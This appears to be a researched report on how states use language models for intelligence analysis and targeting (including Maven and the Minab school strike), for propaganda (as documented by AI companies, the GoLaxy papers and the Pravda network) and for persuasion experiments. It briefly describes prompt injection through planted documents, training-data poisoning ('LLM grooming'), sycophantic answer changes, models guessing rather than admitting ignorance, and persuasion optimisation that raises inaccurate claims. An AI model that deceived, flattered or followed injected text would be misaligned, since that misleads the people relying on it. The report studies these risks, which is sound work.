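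The agency could run a second, slower model over the flagged messages. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, about 98 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant messages would remain, so roughly one flag in eleven would be right. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because if one model wrongly flags a fisherman's joke about missiles, the other may well flag it too. The second model also can't recover the relevant message that the first one missed.

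### Analysis and drafting

The CIA has a tool called OSIRIS for public sources. The Cipher Brief describes it as a system in which language models summarise large amounts of open material and analysts ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. It is the agency's best-documented use of a language model for analysis, and the material is unclassified.

The most detailed account of AI use on secret material is a speech by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, in April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the projects included data processing and translation.

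The rest of the speech was about plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's professional standards, but would not "do the thinking". The agency plans to build them into all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

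The CIA's first AI-generated report has attracted more attention than the evidence supports. Semafor reported in its headline that no human was involved, while Defense One, covering the same speech, reported only that the CIA had used AI to generate a report, without naming the subject or the model. That description could fit a one-page digest of foreign newspapers or an assessment of a nuclear programme. It is documented that the CIA produced one such report, but there is no documentation of its quality.

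Ellis also said that analysts were working out how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. But DiMolfetta quotes Ellis's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying in mid-2026 that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the agency has to move fast.

### Maven, where analysis meets targeting

The Maven Smart System is the best-known military system that uses a language model for intelligence work. Palantir builds it for the Pentagon, and it combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepts and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

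Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person confirms or rejects the label. The software then ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. All of this can work without a language model, but Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, says language models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and help develop possible courses of action. Users can also question the system in plain English.

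Use of Maven has grown quickly during the war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon officials as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, and that the system helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to CSIS, the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

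The claims about speed are hard to check. One unnamed official said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army unit's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing judgement, but none of these figures measures how many of the targets were correct.

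Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. The Decoder cites the Washington Post's claim that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes the usual reading of such reports, describing Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets.

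Some of this disagreement probably comes from using "Claude" and "Maven" interchangeably. It is well established that Maven helped select targets and that Claude was part of Maven, but the Pentagon has not explained what Claude contributed to any particular strike. Maven may have changed models since, because by September the department had moved most of its classified work away from Anthropic.

### The school in Minab

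On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, according to investigators' preliminary findings reported by the New York Times and cited by Defense One. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school remained a target.

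Defense One infers that Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could verify them. That is plausible, since 1,000 targets would take 500 hours to check if each careful check took half an hour. But planners normally prepare many of a campaign's first targets long before it starts, so haste on the day may not have caused the mistake. People have also made this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, partly because it relied on outdated maps.

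Later reports put more emphasis on AI's role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises the same Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, since Pentagon policy requires it, but human approval adds little protection if the person doesn't check the recommendation.

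No public evidence shows that a language model caused the strike. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compared every proposed target with recent images and a list of schools might have caught the error, if someone kept both up to date.

### How models fail by the analysts' own rules

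The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out standards for American intelligence analysts in its 2015 *Intelligence Community Directive 203*. Their analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which include describing how credible sources are, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternative explanations.

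A model can break the rule on sources by inventing a fact. In a report on the missile ship, it might write that the vessel left port on 3 May when no document gives a date. Retrieval makes this less likely and lets the software attach a source to each sentence. However, the model may cite a real report for a claim that the report doesn't support, and an analyst who sees the footnote may not open the report.

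Misplaced confidence is harder to spot. The directive defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent, but a model may write "very likely" simply because the phrase is common in intelligence reports. An agency can check whether a model's use of these terms matches the definitions by collecting a few hundred of its judgements and counting how many came true. This takes months or years, and few offices will have done it for the model they are using now.

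Models also tend to agree with the person asking. *SycEval*, a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, challenged three commercial models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. In about 15 per cent of cases, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Those models are now old, but the result points to a risk for analysts. An analyst who asks for evidence that the ship is carrying missiles will get it, but may not be told about the customs record that lists tractors. It helps to ask for the best case against the missile theory in a separate conversation.

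An adversary could also plant instructions for the model in documents that an agency later captures. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. Even that low rate is a risk, because an intelligence service can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

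Analysts are the last safeguard, but they may stop checking the models' output. People check a tool less carefully after it has been right many times. Fluent prose makes this worse, because it hides the uncertainty that readers could detect in a badly written draft. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told Defense One that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce. He was talking about compliance with the law, though, which doesn't ensure that an answer is accurate.

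Ellis's plan to use AI to check drafts against the standards should help with some of this. A model can detect when a draft offers no alternative explanation or uses "likely" and "very likely" for the same judgement, but it can't determine from the draft whether the informant on the dock was lying.

### Test results from 2025 and 2026

Answering questions about current events and citing sources may be the closest public equivalent to an analyst's daily work. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing, which comes first among the directive's tradecraft standards, was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per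 cent had major factual errors. The study used free consumer versions, and models have improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates today.

More recent tests measure guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and calculates, for those they fail to answer correctly, how often they gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that they didn't know. In November 2026 the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent. In late October it was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

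These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models each know the answer to 700 questions out of 1,000. A model that guesses on 59 per cent of the other 300 gives 177 wrong answers, so a fifth of all its answers are false. A model that guesses on 4 per cent gives 12, so fewer than 2 per cent are false. An agency choosing a model for analysis should care about this difference at least as much as about which model ranks first overall, and Gemini 4 Argon's low figure shows that a leading model can guess rarely.

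Forecasting is the most encouraging area. The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* compares the probabilities that models and people give on unresolved questions, including questions about armed conflict. Once the outcomes are known, it scores the forecasts by the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, known as the Brier score. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute put "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Those are roughly the scores for giving 72 per cent and 68 per cent, respectively, to everything that then happens. The best models had already overtaken the typical member of the public.

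Based on the trend at the time, the institute expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The best current models may therefore have caught up already. Even if they haven't, they would be useful to an intelligence agency because they can produce a thousand forecasts in a morning, far more than a superforecaster could.

The evidence on war-gaming is less reassuring, although Weissgold told Fortune that war-gaming would be a "killer app" for generative AI. *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, set three leading models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95 per cent of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models reasoned skilfully about deception and reputation, but an analyst who used them to predict a real government's behaviour would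 need some reason to think that the government was equally willing to use nuclear weapons.

### What public tests leave out

Models may perform better or worse on secret data than on public tests. Intercepts are fragments, often in dialect or code, and some of the people who produce them are trying to deceive the listener. Public benchmarks contain little of this kind of material, so their scores may overstate how well the models work. But an agency can also give a model a satellite photograph taken that morning, which no contestant in a public forecasting tournament has.

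Many intelligence questions have no confirmed answer to check a model's report against. For example, nobody may ever find out what a ship was carrying. Agencies could still test models on old cases whose outcome they know, and they may have done so, but any results would be classified. The models on sealed networks also tend to be older than those on public leaderboards, and analysts use them alongside search tools and colleagues, which the leaderboard tests leave out.

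### The case for the tools, and the doubts

Former officials who favour the models mostly cite the volume of data and competition. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such systems existed, people spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA chief data scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agencies need the best chips and models "on a timeline that matches the threat". In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices.

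Critics seldom deny that the tools are fast. The Cipher Brief's article points out that an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days while other agencies comment and someone validates the sources. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at RAND, argues that human intelligence still matters. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that secrecy creates a "Catch-22", because a model given enough secret information to be useful holds too much of it. Shashank Joshi of the Economist, quoted in Defense One, has a more basic objection to Maven. He grants its "operational excellence" but sees no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war.

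Cukor's figure is the best argument for the tools, though it is only one man's estimate. If analysts no longer spend nearly all their time collecting files, they could spend much more of it checking whether the files are right. But managers can also use the time saved to cut staff or to ask for more reports and targets. The army exercise reached its old speed with one-hundredth of the people, and the officials who described the Minab review to Bloomberg listed staff cuts among the causes. An agency that wants the models to make its analysis more accurate as well as faster will have to keep enough people to check their output.

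## What is the evidence that states use language models for propaganda?

States use language models for propaganda. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported that people linked to China, Russia, Iran and other states had used the companies' models to write posts, news articles, radio scripts and campaign plans. These operators mostly used ordinary commercial accounts, and most of their campaigns reached few people. The US military wants similar tools for its own influence operations, but the public evidence consists only of plans. None of this evidence shows a frontier model producing propaganda inside a classified facility.

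### What the AI companies found

The developer of a public chatbot can read what a suspicious user typed and then search social media for the same text. A word-for-word match firmly links the model to the post. The link to a government is usually weaker, because it depends on what users revealed about themselves, the language they typed in and whose interests the posts served.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a revealing Chinese case. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead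 without its help. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report on several platforms, but almost nobody had seen the posts, and the most popular video they found had four views.

The user also pasted reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others and thousands of fake accounts. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports, but some details matched public evidence, including a fake obituary for a living dissident that spread in August 2023.

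View counts understate the harm of posts meant to frighten a dissident into silence, because only the dissident needs to read them. According to the user's reports, some targets posted less or stopped entirely.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of accounts, both probably Chinese. One appeared to belong to a private company working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. The other made cartoons about US tariffs. OpenAI may overstate the campaigns' importance, because it depends on data centres and the second group had ties to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT. However, it also reported that neither campaign got much of a response.

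Russian operators have tried more elaborate disguises. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a group, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned after a ban and wrote for audiences in Africa and Britain. Another probably Russian user wrote articles for African news sites, many of them published under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who does not seem to exist. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a campaign to promote a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles investigators checked on its website, 34 were copies of other people's work. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the site, but most of the deception was in the website itself.

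### Radio stations, seminaries and the United Nations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, including several with closer ties to governments. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. Anthropic linked this person to an influence organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, is thought to have controlled since late 2023. The operator also used Claude to write staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia, and to help score employees' articles when deciding whom to dismiss. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

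Three Claude accounts in Iran belonged to people working in or for state propaganda institutions, including one person at a "command room" in a seminary in Mashhad. They used Claude to write campaign manuals and turn official intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages. An employee of a Russian state broadcaster used Claude to write captions and scripts from SVR and defence ministry material.

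These two cases are especially relevant because they combine intelligence services' material, a language model and propaganda. But the operators did the work on an American company's servers, where the company's investigators could read it. At least some of the Iranian material was already public, and the Russian material may have been too.

Anthropic also linked one operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran about 300 fake accounts and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. In its summary, Anthropic describes the testimony as "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its discussion of the case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience.

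Google has been the most sceptical of the three companies about results. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that influence operators used AI for research, writing and translation. Its analysts had not found the resulting material in circulation and saw no "breakthrough capabilities", but they did find a pro-Russian campaign that seemed to have cloned real journalists' voices. A month later, Sadowski and Wahlstrom's *The Bear Necessities* (2026) said that pro-Russian operators were increasingly using generative AI.

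### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI and Anthropic rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far material spreads, not how many people it persuades. A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform. By Category Three, a campaign has reached several platforms, and in Category Four it reaches established media.

| Operation | Linked to | Main use of the model | Category | Reported by |
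|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data-centre and tariff posts** | China | Comments and cartoons | One | OpenAI |
| **Burke Institute** | Russia | Promotional posts | Low Three | OpenAI |
| **Three propaganda institutions** | Iran | Manuals, plans and posts | Three | Anthropic |
| **Fake accounts and UN testimony** | United Arab Emirates | Testimony, briefs and dossiers | Three | Anthropic |
| **Rybar network** | Russia | Translations and comments | High Three | OpenAI |
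| **Articles for African news sites** | Probably Russia | Long articles | Low Four | OpenAI |
| **Radio Lengo Songo** | Russia | Scripts, posts and staff management | Four | Anthropic |

The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment on how much an account affects a post's reach. Rybar is a Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Since the posts all came from the same prompt, the difference in views probably came mainly from the accounts.

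Anthropic's cases fit this explanation, because the material that reached the most real people went out through state media, including FM radio and global television. A government that already owns a radio station gets more from a language model than one that has to build an audience with fake accounts.

### From public services to downloaded models

Company reports can cover only a company's own customers and what those customers reveal about their other tools. The reports still contain signs that some operators also run models on their own machines. The Chinese police-linked user wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which both have public weights. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and it also couldn't explain why the two groups it exposed in June had used American models when China's strategy favoured local ones.

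Operators who get caught have a reason to switch models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards hindered them. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a surveillance system, which the government then ran locally with other models. A propaganda office could also switch to models it runs locally.

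Using a publicly available AI service can expose a secret operation. The police-linked user gave OpenAI an account of the whole programme by asking ChatGPT to edit reports about it, although ChatGPT never helped plan the campaign against Takaichi. A local copy of DeepSeek could have edited those reports without any outsider seeing them.

### The GoLaxy papers

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that appears to sell propaganda technology to the Chinese state. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former US defence official now at Vanderbilt University, received a link to a collection of Chinese-language PDFs, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Vanderbilt published nearly 400 pages of them that September.

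In public, GoLaxy described itself as a firm that gathers data and analyses public opinion for Chinese companies and the government. In the papers, it claimed it could change public opinion for the government and aim messages at individual internet users, according to the New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It called its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* adds that the company used DeepSeek and created fake profiles. The researchers also found files on more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders, according to GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns*.

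A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and the papers indicate that it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. However, Defense One (2025) noted that there was no public confirmation that the government directly controlled it.

It is less clear how much of the system GoLaxy had used. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote in an essay, also published in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), that the company was "already undertaking such operations". The Times was more cautious in one passage, describing what the posts could do "once put into use", but it also reported that GoLaxy had run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy called the Times's account misinformation and denied building a bot network or working on elections.

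Vanderbilt has published the papers, so anyone who reads Chinese can check what they contain. They are good evidence of what a Chinese company with state ties was offering, but weaker evidence of what it delivered. A company's description of its own product is weak evidence that the product works, just as a Chinese army supplier's list of customers is weak evidence of whom it supplies. A file on a member of Congress also doesn't show that anyone sent that person a message. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, are cautious about GoLaxy's clients, describing it as a firm that "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military.

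### Pravda, a network written for chatbots

A pro-Russian network called Pravda tries to influence what other people's language models write. Its roughly 150 websites republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, which is about 66 per site per day.

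Few people read the network's sites. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI systems, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

A developer might collect the articles from the web as training data, and their claims could then affect the model's weights. A chatbot with a search tool might also find one of the articles while answering a question and repeat its claims. Search is quicker and works best on obscure subjects, because a search for a little-known Ukrainian village, for example, may turn up few other pages.

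In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story 33.55 per cent of the time and gave no answer 18.22 per cent of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. They corrected it the remaining 48 per cent or so of the time.

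NewsGuard asked only about stories it already knew the network had pushed. The rate of Russian propaganda in answers to ordinary questions must be far lower than a third, though the result is often misread as applying to all chatbot answers. NewsGuard also could not establish that Pravda had caused the errors, because the same stories came from Russian state media and other sites. It did not publish separate results for each chatbot, and all ten have changed since.

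A sealed network would block only one of these routes. A government model that can't search the live web won't find new Pravda articles. But if Pravda's claims affected the model's weights during training, that effect would still be there when the agency installed it.

### What US Special Operations Command asked for

The clearest American evidence is a document from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the country's special forces. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, published in August 2025, describes it as a kind of wish list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. SOCOM asked for teams of AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations", as well as cameras and directed-energy weapons.

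SOCOM wanted software that would collect posts from the internet, analyse the situation and respond with messages that suited SOCOM's objectives. It also wanted the software to "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material that friendly accounts could cite. If people tried to discredit the messages, the software was supposed to be able to look into their "profiles, networks, and systems" and write something to influence them personally. In the quoted passages, "systems" could mean anything from their social media accounts to their computers.

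The second half of the request was for a simulation in which agents would imitate the members of a planning team and try out campaigns on simulated people, groups and eventually "entire societies". For example, a planner might write two messages about a new naval base and compare how 1,000 simulated residents, each with an age, a job and political views, react to them before sending anything to a real person. Those reactions would still be a model's guesses about how people react. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that in a poorly understood country the AI would probably tell officers "what they already want to hear".

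SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, did not deny the plan. He told The Intercept that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities" under rules that require human oversight. He said that its online influence work complied with US law and policy and did not target the American public.

SOCOM's wish list does not show that anyone built, bought or used the software it describes, and neither does the Chinese army's tender for a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda systems. The wish list is weaker evidence than the tender because SOCOM was planning years ahead, while the Chinese army was already seeking bids.

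Supporters and critics both point to China and Russia. William Marcellino of RAND told The Intercept that answering automated propaganda campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, replied that the same tools work equally well for attack and defence. She also warned that opponents could hijack the AI agents, which might then publish things their operators did not intend.

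### How ready was the Pentagon?

RAND published a study of the same subject a month before the SOCOM document came out. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office, commissioned the study, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025). The researchers interviewed 18 experts from the Defense Department, companies and government research organisations, according to UNDEF's Spanish-language summary, *Adquisición de IA Generativa para el DoD de EE.UU*.

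RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) supports buying the technology and concludes that it could "dramatically improve" the analysis, planning and assessment of influence work. But it found "a lack of substantial investment and unity of effort". So in mid-2025, the people interviewed for the report, who knew the field, did not think the Pentagon's influence staff were well equipped with these tools. That is some evidence against a large secret programme at the time, though they may not have known about every programme or been free to discuss it.

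This could have changed since then, with the spread of GenAI.mil and the May 2026 agreements on secret networks. But a contract for influence software that named a supplier and a delivery date would be much stronger evidence than either of these.

### American campaigns before language models

The US military has run covert online propaganda before. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of Twitter and Facebook accounts that US Central Command secretly ran. The accounts spread fake news articles against Russia and Iran, but they attracted little attention until their exposure, which embarrassed the Pentagon.

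In 2024 Reuters revealed another campaign, which could have cost lives. During the pandemic, the Defense Department had secretly used social media to turn people against China's Sinovac vaccine. Its posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization had described it as safe and effective. According to The Intercept's account of the Reuters investigation, officials feared that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China.

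The two campaigns show that the military has been willing to hide its role in propaganda and can keep such a campaign out of the news for years, but neither is evidence about AI. Brooking also concludes from this record that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective".

### Is a classified model doing this work?

None of the evidence above shows a frontier model producing propaganda in a classified facility. The company reports cover publicly available services. The SOCOM document is a request, and the May agreements don't mention propaganda. The GoLaxy papers describe a company's product, apparently built partly on a model that anyone can download.

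The closest match is the claim about DeepSeek and Qwen by a user linked to Chinese police. If it is true, a state body has run models locally to support covert influence operations. But the models could have run on a server in a police office with an ordinary internet connection, rather than on a classified network. DeepSeek-R1 was also close to the frontier only when it came out, in January 2025.

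This silence is only weak evidence that no such system exists. Nearly all the firm evidence in this field comes from AI companies reading users' prompts, which they normally can't do on a sealed network.

There are good reasons to expect governments to use classified models for some of this work. An influence team may want to combine intercepted calls with informants' reports to work out which local leaders are wavering, and it can't put that material into a public chatbot. It will also want to hide the plan and the sponsor's name from the model's developer. In the United States, an officer who already has a frontier model on a secret network could ask it to draft propaganda without a special programme.

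A government that only wanted privacy wouldn't need a classified facility, because it could run downloaded weights on any computer it controls. A sealed network is worth the extra expense only if the model will handle secrets.

The strongest reasons for doubt arise because the messages have to appear on the open internet. SOCOM wanted software that could answer posts in real time, but on an air-gapped network someone would have to carry each new post in and each reply out. An approved link between the networks would be faster, but it would also create a regular route out of a system that holds secrets. The agent would also be reading text written by strangers, some of whom would try to make it reveal classified information. Few security officers would therefore give the same agent access to both informants' reports and replies on X.

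Writing posts also takes very little computing power. At 100 tokens each, the 50,000 posts that the Chinese unit counted come to 5 million tokens. At the rate assumed earlier for hosted models, a server with eight chips could produce them in just over ten minutes. Smaller models write acceptable posts, and a better model would not have given Rybar's least popular account more followers. Frontier models may be more persuasive, but states don't need them to produce posts in large numbers.

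These arguments are consistent if governments divide the work. The classified model would help choose audiences, compare plans, test messages on simulated people and judge the results, which are mostly the tasks where RAND expected the greatest gains. People would then carry short instructions to an unclassified system, where a cheaper model would write the posts. On this account, US staff with access to classified models have probably already used them for some planning, though this is an inference from access and motive. A sealed frontier model that runs fake accounts around the clock is unlikely, because a government would have to accept serious security risks for work that a downloaded model can do.

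## Would a classified frontier model make propaganda more effective?

A classified frontier model would probably make mass propaganda only slightly more effective. In experiments, AI chatbots have shifted people's political views by several points on a 100-point scale and have out-argued champion debaters. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbots, which most targets of propaganda never do. A state can also get most of the persuasive power measured so far from a model that anyone can download. Classified hosting would be more useful for an operation aimed at a few carefully chosen people.

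### Five stages of a campaign

Suppose a government wants the residents of a foreign port town to vote against a new naval base. It has to write the messages (production), decide who should see them (targeting), get those people to notice them (delivery) and persuade them (belief change). The change has to last until the vote (persistence).

The ability to produce propaganda stopped limiting its effectiveness years ago. In a 2024 experiment with about 8,200 Americans, published in PNAS Nexus, Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared real propaganda articles with versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among people who had read no article, 24 per cent agreed with a set of propaganda claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who had read the real articles and 44 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's versions. A model far weaker than any a state would now put on a secret network could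 therefore already write propaganda almost as persuasive as real propaganda.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers have studied belief change more than any other stage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

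| Change to the chatbot | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| **Ten times more computing power in training** | 1.6 |
| **A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size** | 3.5 |
| **A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models)** | 2.3 |
| **The same method with commercial models** | 0.6 |
| **An instruction to use facts and evidence** | 2.3 |
| **Personal information about the participant** | 0.4 |

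The versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run. Post-training affected persuasiveness more than size did, and among commercial models size was barely linked to persuasiveness. A state that managed to build a secret model with ten times the computing power of any public one might therefore gain a point or two in persuasiveness.

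The researchers trained the second model in the table, a reward model, on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the other person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model chose among them. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the GPT-4o of August 2024. However, the reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the whole system would not have fitted on a laptop. A state that wanted to avoid OpenAI would need to train a replacement reward model from public weights.

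Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, and the errors seem to be a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

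### Voters, debaters and petitions

People's views on candidates in a national election are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary published with the study in Nature, reports that views shifted by 2 to 3 points out of 100 and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. According to Science in Poland, the effect was nearly three times as large among about 1,500 Canadian voters, but fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from citing facts.

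*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare for weeks. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and they beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

The advantage came from volume. The debaters wrote 54-word replies in about 95 seconds, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

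This matters for covert propaganda because an account posing as a dock worker can't plausibly send 300 words of statistics within a second. An operator running fake accounts would have to give up much of the models' advantage over experts. The models would still be valuable, since few governments could hire a thousand champion debaters.

Propaganda may also aim to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with a model made British participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore get people in the port town who already oppose the base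 to sign a petition without changing anyone's mind. Signing a petition takes only a minute, though, so the result may not carry over to joining a protest.

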